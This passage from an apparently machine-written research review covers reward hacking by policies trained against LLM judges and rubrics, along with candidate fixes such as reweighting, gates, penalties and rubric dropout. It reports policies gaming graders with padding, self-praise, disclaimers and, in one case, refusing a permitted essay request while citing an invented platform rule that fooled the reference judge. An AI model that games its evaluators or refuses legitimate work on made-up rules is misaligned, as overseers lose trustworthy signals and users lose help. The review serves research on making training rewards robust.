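| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy improved only on completeness, which its rubrics mostly rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for including some content or feature, so adding material could raise the reward and seldom lowered it. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers met more of the criteria for including content or features (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for correctness or avoiding faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. An answer can meet one of those criteria with a single sentence advising the reader to see a doctor.

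Longer answers also contained more factual errors. Criteria that required the judge to verify correctness carried only 3.6% of the weight, so a wrong statement in an otherwise thorough answer usually didn't lower the score. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more wrong claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong did not rise (correlation −0.01). The added errors seem to come from making more claims, though correlations can't establish the cause.

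A contract rubric of this type would reward a policy for restating every clause. The resulting summary could contain the right notice period, and a perfect judge would give it full marks, but the user would have to search several pages to find it.

The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions listed conciseness as a quality and told the graders to put a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A designer who cared more about completeness might have written instructions that made the trained policy look better, though they presumably wouldn't have rewarded false medical claims. The loss also depended on the prompts. The same policy's overall grade fell by 1.02 on the prompts above but by only 0.24 on HealthBench's prompts.

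A better judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. According to GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with gpt-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 in the run with GPT-OSS-120B, but the HealthBench score rose in both. HealthBench is also a set of rubrics, with 76% of its weight on whether answers include particular things, so it can miss the same faults as the training rubrics. A developer who checks a rubric-trained policy only against another rubric may therefore not notice that its answers have become worse to read.

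### Planted biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL in which they planted one bias at a time. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against its rubric, and this clean grade served as the independent measure. A second copy checked whether the answer had a certain feature. The reward was

R = clean grade + 0.5 × b,

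where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy was Qwen3-4B. The four features were particular words, a warm closing, praise of the answer itself and a rigid three-part layout. Wang and colleagues tried each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of detailed writing instructions, which makes eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

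| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | Never | Not reported |
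| HealthBench | Three-part layout | Never | Not reported |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and poor answers. If one in five good answers praises itself (odds of 1 to 4) and one in three poor answers does (odds of 1 to 2), the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the rewarded feature goes together with good work, but their figures support a narrower claim. The first three biases the policy exploited rewarded features that were roughly unrelated to quality, with ratios close to 1. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the clean part of the reward worked against it and probably delayed its discovery. Six runs can't establish much more than that, and the three earliest are not in the predicted order. Exploitation also began sooner with a larger bonus.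 When the bonus was for particular words on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

The policy never exploited two of the biases, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it hardly ever wrote answers with the relevant features. Health answers, for example, seldom have a rigid three-part layout. This explanation fits the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues, under which a policy gets no reward for an exploit it never produces. The policy might still have found these biases in a longer run.

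Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of trials and the others in 95% to 100%. A small policy's limited ability can therefore slow an exploit, and a more capable policy would slow it less.

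The exploits damaged the skill the training was meant to improve. Training on the clean grade raised the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 31.7% to 33.3%. The three policies that exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8% to 47.4%, and the policies that exploited a bias scored 44.4%, 43.2% and 36.1%. Only the last, which had learned to praise itself, scored below the untrained policy.

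Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares two answers to the same request, didn't reliably reflect the damage. The VerInstruct policy that had lost the most on IFBench scored 10.5%, slightly above the untrained policy's 10.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader favors some of the same features that the training judge rewarded.

A planted bias is easier to exploit than most natural ones. The bonus was worth half of the normal grading scale, and the second judge checked only for the feature that earned it. A natural bias, such as one toward confident phrasing, is probably weaker and less regular, so the step counts in the table are not forecasts for other judges.

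### Policies that fool the reference judge too

A stronger model is useful as an independent measure only if the policy can't fool it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before it grades makes a better reward. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in the rubric experiment, as their reference judge. It graded answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges, all based on Qwen3, on about 164,000 of its grades.

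The non-reasoning judges learned to output a grade directly. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then learned to predict its grades through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

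Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned the top grade of 9 from the training judge, while the reference judge's grades rose and then dropped. With larger judges, the drop came later and the peak was higher. A KL penalty didn't prevent the drop, and neither did giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each request.

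For policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's grades kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Those grades alone suggest that the training succeeded.

Liu and colleagues then read over 100 answers from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When a user asked for 350 words on habits worth changing, the policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and quoted an invented rule that banned this exact request. The reference judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The policy used the same strategy in all the answers they read.

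The judge's prompt already contained a rule against answers that try to manipulate the grade. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times, with instructions aimed at this trick, but the reference judge still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. When GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, the Llama policy beat the baseline model's answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored 39.1%, but another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2%. The other two policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge did not do as well on this benchmark.

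Like the Llama policy, an agent that Froger and colleagues trained on Gaia2 had learned to write for its judge instead of the user, but its method was cruder. On search tasks, it filled the text of its only graded action with code, which overwhelmed the judge.

Better agreement with the reference judge does not explain the reasoning judges' results. The table shows agreement on ordinary answers, corrected for chance, where 100 is perfect agreement.

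| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 85.9 | Very good |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 89.3 | Very good |

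The 8-billion-parameter judge without the imitation stage and the 4-billion-parameter judge with it agreed with the reference judge equally well, yet training policies against them led to opposite results. The reference judge gave poor ratings even to policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table. Testing the judges on ordinary answers would not have predicted either finding.

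Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. But the small judges may also have acquired the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating that reasoning, so that a policy that learned to exploit one judge could exploit both. Policies trained with the other judges learned tricks that worked only on those judges, not on the reference judge. Copied weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 had the same weakness and nobody had trained the small judges to imitate it.

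Imitation alone wasn't enough either. Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got lower ratings from the reference judge as training went on. The same happened with 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned from shorter reasoning, and the effect was strongest for the judge with the shortest reasoning, about 43 tokens per grade.

If a small judge is trained to imitate a large model, the large model's approval is weak evidence that a policy trained against that judge has improved. Developers may still be tempted to use the same large model to train the judge and to measure quality, because imitation is an easy way to improve a small judge. In this experiment, only reading the answers exposed the failure.

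### Correct answers that the judge rejects

In the runs above, policies exploited judges that gave credit too freely. Rejecting good answers usually does less harm, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a case in which it does a lot of harm.

Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 120 steps to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge accepted more than half of such answers. The judges had no reference answers. Yue and Vance measured the results against an answer key and supplemented this with an audit using a stronger model.

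At its normal threshold, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. The judge then accepted an answer only if it assigned a probability above 0.98 that the answer was correct, and it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96.

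The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known before, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

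To show that those few verdicts were the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge and varied only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. Llama refused to answer 31% of questions about former-state capitals it knew when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected.

Four rejections may have had such a large effect because they made declining more rewarding than answering. If the list also rejected the five answers that Llama got wrong, it accepted 12 of the 17 answers (71%) when it rejected none of the other 12, and answering had a higher average reward than declining. When it rejected four of those 12, it accepted 8 of 17 (47%), and declining had a slightly higher average reward.

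The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. Policies trained with strict judges refused to give answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally frequent random rejections. The judges had only changed which questions the policies refused. A majority vote of five judges was no better, because the judges rejected the same answers.

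A milder threshold, at which the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Two of the four judges still made Llama refuse about 40% of the questions about capitals of former states that it knew how to answer. Exact checkers can cause similar damage. On one dataset, the answer key was a list of short strings, and it failed to match 37% to 39% of correct answers. Llama trained with that key refused 70% of new questions, and the Qwen policy refused all of them in four of six runs.

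Yue and Vance also found that wrong answers a judge had accepted had little effect beyond the questions concerned. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. A policy can memorize that the judge accepts a certain wrong capital for one country, but this doesn't help it with others. A preference for a certain form does carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave them to new questions in all eight runs.

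This difference helps explain the exploits in the other experiments. Longer answers, safety disclaimers, self-praise and invented rules work on many prompts, so each success makes the policy more likely to use them on others. A wrong notice period that one judge accepts in one contract is less likely to spread, unless the policy learns a general habit, such as stating a standard period without checking the clause.

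As an alternative to the judge, Yue and Vance had each policy grade itself. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times, and any answer that came up at least 20 times became the accepted one. If no answer did, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, these policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, on a 100-point scale, and they refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals they knew. The method needs short answers that a script can compare, so it can't replace a judge for contract summaries. It also failed where a policy was overconfident, which a developer can't detect without some labelled answers.

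### Does a better judge solve the problem?

The results differ on how much a better judge helps. In the rubric runs, replacing gpt-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B stopped the growth in false credit. Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges only postponed the decline. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairs of judge and policy, and measured separately how deeply the policy fooled the judge and how soon it began to. Policies fooled judges less deeply when the judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Within a model family, the larger judge also did better. But a judge's skill was not clearly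 related to how soon exploitation started. Twelve pairs were too few to tell whether the judge's own skill or its lead over the policy matters. A developer could reasonably expect a better judge to be fooled less deeply, but could not count on it to delay exploitation.

The length of training may matter too. The medical policies trained for fewer than 500 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies found their most effective trick after 700 to 1,000 steps, and it worked on GPT-OSS-120B, the judge whose exploitation rate had stayed steady in the rubric experiment. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because steps in the two experiments involved different amounts of data. A rubric also makes that trick harder, since a refusal can't easily pass a criterion such as "states the recommended dose". Still, the steady rate shows only that the policy found no such trick in that run.

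### What small models can show about larger ones

The policies in these experiments had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Many of the judges were also small. The results may therefore not apply to the largest models.

Some exploitation persists even when the judge is much larger than the policy. A policy with 8 billion parameters fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The problem with incomplete rubrics doesn't depend on the judge's ability, and a more capable policy would probably be better at filling an answer with everything the rubric rewards.

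Other results may change with scale, but the direction isn't obvious. A more capable policy gets more answers right, which leaves fewer wrong ones for a judge to accept, as in Zhou's experiments. But it can also produce exploits that are difficult for a smaller one, such as the three-part layout in CHERRL. The only direct comparison of policy sizes covered here used three versions of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and found the same rise in false credit for each, but it used one weak judge and one run per size.

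The results about refusals may be the hardest to extend to other settings. They come from short factual questions and from policies that a strong KL penalty kept close to their starting point. Yue and Vance also tried a different task, deciding which requests to refuse, but could not tell whether the effect would appear there because the judges' wrong rejections did not cluster in any category.

Exact rates and step counts are not a reliable guide to how other models will behave. Even within CHERRL, with the same policy and judge, changing the rewarded feature moved the start of exploitation on HealthBench from step 68 to step 460.

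## Whether reweighting the criteria removes the exploit

A developer who finds that a wrong summary outscores a right one can change the judge, the rubric or the criteria weights. Changing the weights is easiest, because it takes one line of code and no new judge calls. Whether it can work depends on the scores the judge already gives.

### When new weights can put the honest answer ahead

Let hₖ be the judge's score for an honest answer on criterion k, and xₖ its score for an exploit. The difference between their rewards is

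R(exploit) − R(honest) = w₁(x₁ − h₁) + w₂(x₂ − h₂) + … + w_K(x_K − h_K).

The exploit gets the higher weighted score when this sum is positive. An exploit *dominates* the honest answer if the judge scores it at least as high on every criterion. In that case, every term is non-negative as long as the weights are, so no set of non-negative weights puts the honest answer ahead. If the honest answer scores higher on even one criterion, the developer can put it ahead by giving that criterion all the weight.

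In the contract example, suppose an honest summary gets 0.9 for the notice period, 0.6 for completeness, 0.7 for clarity and 0.6 for citing the clause. An exploit with the wrong period gets 1.0 on the last three. Let w be the weight on the notice period, with the rest shared equally. The honest summary trails by an average of 0.367 on the other criteria, so if it leads by g on the notice period, it wins when

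w > 0.367 / (0.367 + g).

If the judge notices the wrong period and gives it 0.1, the honest summary's lead is 0.8 and w has to exceed 0.31. The rubric's weight of 0.4 is enough, so the honest summary wins, 0.74 to 0.64. If the judge misses the error and gives the wrong period 0.85, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and w has to exceed 0.88. At a weight of 0.4, the exploit wins, 0.94 to 0.74.

Ordinary rubrics don't give any criterion a weight near 0.88. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), which compares ways of combining rubric scores, uses weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. In the contract rubric, those weights would give the notice period half of the total. To reach 0.88, the notice period would have to count 22 times as much as each of the other criteria, which would get about 0.04 each. If the judge's score for the notice period then varied by 0.05 from call to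 call, the reward would move by 0.044, more than the whole difference between an unreadable summary and a perfectly clear one.

Even a weight of 0.88 works only while the judge scores the wrong period below 0.9. A search that changes the wording around "30 days" may find a version that scores 0.95, and that version would dominate the honest summary.

With a pass-or-fail judge, the lead is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If the judge passes 95% of right notice periods and 65% of wrong ones, the lead averages 0.30. A weight above 0.55 should be enough for that average lead, but training favours the kinds of wrong summary that the judge almost always accepts. For those, the lead is about zero, so increasing the weight doesn't help.

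Reweighting is the right repair when the verifier detects a fault but penalizes it too little. *HERALD* (2026) examines a reward for search agents in which a program flags citations of passages that the agent never retrieved. The reward averages this flag with six others and gives the average a weight of 0.55, so one such citation lowers the reward by only 0.079. Grounding in the sources has a weight of 1.05, so the citation increases the total reward if it raises the grounding score by 0.08. The paper's repair penalizes the flag separately and more heavily, which can work because the program checks for these citations exactly.

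### Two exploits that no weighting can defeat together

A weighting also has to prevent more than one exploit. Suppose a search finds a second poor summary, a single sentence saying that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. It is accurate but nearly useless.

| Summary | Notice period | Completeness | Clarity | Cites clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong period, error missed | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
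| Single sentence | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 65:35 average of the two poor summaries | 0.903 | 0.65 | 0.895 | 0.65 |

If the other criteria share the remaining weight equally, the honest summary beats the wrong one only when the notice period's weight is above 0.88, and beats the single sentence only when that weight is below 0.8, so no weight achieves both. Sharing the remaining weight unequally doesn't help, because the two poor summaries' average score, shown in the last row, is higher than the honest summary's score on every criterion. Their average reward is therefore higher under any weights, so at least one of them beats the honest summary.

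This is an instance of a general result that follows from the minimax theorem of game theory. A single set of weights can rank an honest answer above every exploit in a collection if and only if no weighted average of the exploits' scores matches or exceeds the honest answer's scores on every criterion. Further search can only add exploits to the collection, so the range of workable weights shrinks or stays the same.

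### Other ways of combining the scores

Developers have tried several alternatives to the weighted average. The next table applies them to the honest summary and the exploit, with three possible scores for the exploit's notice period.

| Rule | Honest summary | Error seen (0.1) | Error missed (0.85) | After more search (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
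| Zero unless the notice period scores 0.8; otherwise the weighted average | 0.74 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Notice-period score × average of the other three | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lowest of the four scores | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Weighted average, minus 0.5 if the notice period scores below 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average, with the other three capped at 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

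Every alternative rule widens the honest summary's lead when the judge detects the error. If the judge misses it, only the cap keeps the honest summary ahead, and after more search the exploit wins under all six rules (last column). This follows from the dominance argument, because none of these rules lowers the reward when a score rises, so an answer that scores at least as high on every criterion can't get a lower reward.

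There are two ways around this argument. A rule could give a negative weight to something normally good, such as clarity, but this would also train the policy to write unclear summaries. Or the reward could use information that the scores don't contain, such as the result of a program that checks the stated figure against clause 14.2.

### Pass marks

The second rule in the table is a *gate*, a pass mark that an answer must reach before anything else counts. Its main advantage over a weighted sum is that points from other criteria can't make up for a failed one. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), training only on a process reward model's step scores reduced a policy's accuracy to 4.3%. When a reward for correct final answers was added, accuracy still fell to 4.0%. Adding an accurate signal to an exploitable one therefore had little effect, at least in the proportions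 the experiment used.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a model that collected points for correct formatting while failing the problems. It recommends multiplying the format score by correctness instead of adding the two, so that a well-formatted wrong answer scores no higher than a badly formatted one. This fix relies on a training set-up in which answers can be checked for correctness.

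Some gates use a judge for that decision. For the coding model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge inspected each submission that had passed the tests and gave zero reward to those it classified as successful hacks. An exploit then has to get past both the tests and the judge, but one that does still earns full reward. By contrast, *Maco-RL* (2026) moved decisions away from a judge. Permissive grading by a language model had let invalid tool calls through with almost no penalty, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The developers strengthened the execution checks, shortened the agents' runs, and ended any run with zero reward as soon as it made a malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270, but because they made several changes at once, it is hard to say which of them mattered.

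A judge's verdict on the gate can also depend on what else it has to grade. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then as part of a larger set. One response described melatonin as generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classed this as forbidden regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violation when it checked OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which includes that rule. Nearly all such inconsistencies were lenient in this way, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

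These were rules about conduct, not rubric criteria, but many rubric judges also grade all their criteria in one call. A developer who relies on a gate should probably have the judge grade the gating criterion in a separate call.

A gate can penalize honest answers. If the judge wrongly gives the honest summary zero for its notice period, a weighted average cuts its reward from 0.74 to 0.38, while a gate cuts it to zero. Raising the pass mark from 0.8 to 0.88 would exclude the wrong summary that scores 0.85, but also every correct one that scores between those marks. Gates also remove training signal on hard tasks, where many groups contain no passing answer.

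*VeriGate* (2026) recovers some of that signal by using a process reward model only where the check on final answers would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. This produced far fewer wrong answers with high step scores than training on the process reward alone. The risk remains when every answer in a group is wrong, because the step scores alone then determine which wrong answer the policy learns from.

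A gate can apply to only part of the reward. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, counts a criterion as failed if it depends on another that failed. Programs check the criteria that have an unambiguous result, such as an exact name. In the contract rubric, an answer could likewise earn the points for citing the clause only if it gets the notice period right, but still earn points for completeness and clarity either way.

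### Products and minimums

Multiplying by the period score is a softer gate, because a score of 0.5 halves the reward instead of removing it. The policy still learns from partly correct answers, but any error in the period score scales the whole reward. Suppose two summaries give the correct notice period and their other scores are equal. If the judge scores one period 0.9 and the other 0.7 because of how they are worded, the second summary gets 22% less reward.

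Some developers multiply the scores for all the criteria together. With pass-or-fail scores, this is the same as taking the minimum. An answer earns 1 if it passes every criterion and 0 otherwise, so meeting one more criterion changes the reward only if the answer already passes all the others. If the policy meets each criterion 70% of the time, independently of the others, this is true of 34% of answers with four criteria and 4% with ten.

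*ViRA* (2026), a method for training visual agents, derives the same trade-off for a reward that requires correct answers on several versions of an input. Requiring more versions reduces what a policy can earn by guessing without looking. But the credit for getting any one version right is the product of the accuracies on the others, so it shrinks toward zero as the number of versions grows. As a compromise, *ViRA* rewards smaller combinations of correct answers.

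With continuous scores, taking the minimum rewards the policy only for improving the worst criterion. Raising the honest summary's clarity from 0.7 to 0.9 does not change its reward while completeness is at 0.6. In the table, the honest summary gets only 0.60 because of its completeness score, while the wrong summary gets 0.85, so a rule meant to protect the notice period penalizes the honest summary for incompleteness.

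### Penalties and caps

A penalty can make up for a judge that catches an exploit only some of the time. Suppose an exploit earns 1 when the judge misses it and loses p when the judge catches it, which happens with probability q. Its expected reward is

(1 − q) − qp,

which falls below zero only if p is greater than (1 − q)/q. If the judge catches half of the cases, a penalty of 1 is enough to break even. If it catches a tenth, the penalty has to be 9, and if it never catches the exploit, no penalty is large enough. Large penalties are also hard on honest answers. With a penalty of 9, an honest answer that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the time has an expected reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

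*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found that imposing a penalty can reduce hacking far more than correcting the grade. A weak verifier supplied the reward, and a stronger one checked eight groups of answers in each step. When the stronger verifier's verdict replaced the reward, hacking was still at 46.37% late in training. With a penalty and the same rule for choosing groups, it was 0.04%. But in one run with a much heavier penalty of 11.5, hacking fell to 2.0% and later climbed to 44.9%. All of the penalties depended on a stronger verifier that could recognize the exploit.

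Penalties can also correct a criterion that rewards excess. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose developers tested each part of the reward on constructed answers before training. The reward's formatting checks only measured whether the required styling was present, so styling every line would have raised the score. The developers added a penalty for surplus formatting, one of 12 penalties among the reward's 34 components.

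Overlapping penalties change the weights in ways the developer may not intend. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model maintains a growing list of faults, and a judge checks each answer for them. The model is instructed to reject any new entry that resembles an old one, because two versions of a fault would penalise the same behaviour twice.

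A limit on total penalties creates the opposite problem. The reward in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) deducts points for each fault, up to a maximum total. A contract summary that had already reached the maximum through minor faults could misstate the notice period without losing more points. The developer can avoid this by applying the load-bearing deduction outside the limit.

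Capping the scores on easy criteria limits how much an exploit can gain from them. In the table above, capping completeness, clarity and citation at 0.6 gives the two summaries equal scores on all three, so even a lead of 0.05 on the notice period decides which one ranks higher. However, the cap also removes any reward for improving clarity or completeness beyond 0.6. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to find cases where AI agents break their operating rules, uses diminishing returns instead of a fixed cap. Each further violation of the same rule earns less reward, so the model could gain less by repeating one finding.

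In a small test in the same paper, a fourfold change in one of the reward's coefficients altered the number of rules for which the model found violations by at most one out of 20. Replacing the credit for individual rules with a general reward for variety had a larger effect, lowering coverage from 50% to 35%. These results suggest that changing what is rewarded can matter more than changing the weights, but coverage doesn't measure exploitation.

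### Copying from the source

Copying is a useful test case because the copied text often deserves its score on the criterion the judge grades. The problem dates back to at least 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained summarizers on human comparisons and the resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on another.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies policies that answer questions from retrieved passages and earn reward when the passages support their sentences. Copied sentences are rarely unsupported. Suppose a policy copies a share ρ of its sentences, and let s_c and s_a be the rates of support for copied sentences and for those it writes itself. The reward is then

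s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Because s_c is larger than s_a, each additional copied sentence raises the reward. Reweighting support changes the size of this incentive but not its direction. To remove it, the developer has to add a term that penalizes copying or change what earns credit.

The paper tested two common defences. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier and the policy refused more questions. A penalty on copying reduced it to 11.8%, but 67.4% of the output was then vacuous and the policy declined 64.5% of questions. An answer that makes no claim contains nothing unsupported and nothing copied, so it scores well on both measures. The paper's own method rewards individual sentences that the policy wrote itself, instead of giving the whole answer one advantage.

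A program can sometimes detect copying more reliably than a judge. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to turn a LinkedIn member's profile into a short job-search query. A useful query leaves out employers, dates and other details specific to the member. An 8-billion-parameter judge gave the reward, and a 70-billion-parameter model from another family later graded the results on a scale from −1 to 1.

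| Training | Independent judge | Training judge | Average query length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.595 | 0.282 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, simpler rubric that ignored copying | −0.646 | −0.815 | 105.9 |
| GRPO, rubric that penalized copying | 0.559 | 0.374 | 17.1 |
| The same, with a program that detects copying | 0.706 | 0.548 | 17.2 |

With the simpler rubric, the policy copied long stretches of the profile. No reweighting of that rubric's criteria could have supplied the one it lacked, a failure that Mahmoud and colleagues would attribute to the rubric's design and not to the judge. (The scores in the table come from the later, stricter rubrics.)

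The program checked for six consecutive terms copied from the profile, or a copied range of dates. If it found either, it set the reward to −1 without calling the judge. Adding this check raised the independent score by 0.147, the largest effect of any change made under the stricter rubric, but it only covers what a program can recognize.

The gain is hard to interpret. Queries averaged about 17 characters with or without the program, which leaves little room for a copied run of six terms. Models trained with two other algorithms scored 0.688 and 0.702 without the program, and their queries contained no copying. The improvement over the starting model was also 0.265 on the training judge's scores, 2.4 times the 0.111 on the independent judge's. The study gives good evidence that a rubric has to count copying as a fault, but weaker evidence that the program was needed once the rubric did so.

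### Dropping criteria at random

A developer can also keep changing the weights during training instead of looking for better ones. *Rubric Dropout*, a method from Scale AI, removes a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge already grades every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judge calls. Scale Labs called the method a "one-line fix" when presenting it in September 2026.

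The method is meant to make easy habits less reliable ways to raise the reward. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted list can satisfy "well organized" on every prompt. If that criterion is often missing from the reward, the habit helps only some of the time.

The mathematics shows how limited the change is. Let δₖ be an answer's score on criterion k minus the average of its group, and suppose each criterion drops out independently with probability f. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage has

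mean (1 − f) × Σ wₖδₖ and variance f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ².

On average, then, dropout leaves the balance between criteria unchanged. It adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose advantage comes from a single heavily weighted criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition for why dropout might slow narrow exploits, not as an established mechanism. An exploit that dominates the honest answer still dominates it on every subset of the criteria, so dropout never puts the honest answer ahead.

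Scale AI's researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger reference judge on separate benchmarks. The table shows the results for the largest model. "Late score" is the reference judge's average over steps 400 to 600, and "false credit" is the overclaim fraction over the same steps.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: best score | Medical: late score | Medical: false credit | Science: best score | Science: late score | Science: false credit |
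|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

The runs' best scores were close, so dropout helped mostly by reducing the decline afterwards. On the science benchmark, all three runs peaked near step 200. By step 600, the run without dropout had lost 21.5 points and the run with 50% dropout had lost 16.4. Stopping the medical run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 31.2, better than the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training, because finding the peak requires regular grading by a stronger judge, which here cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

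The gains varied among the smaller models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on the medical benchmark with 50% dropout, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points on the science benchmark with 30%. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria led to a late score half a point lower than with no dropout. Each condition was run only once, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

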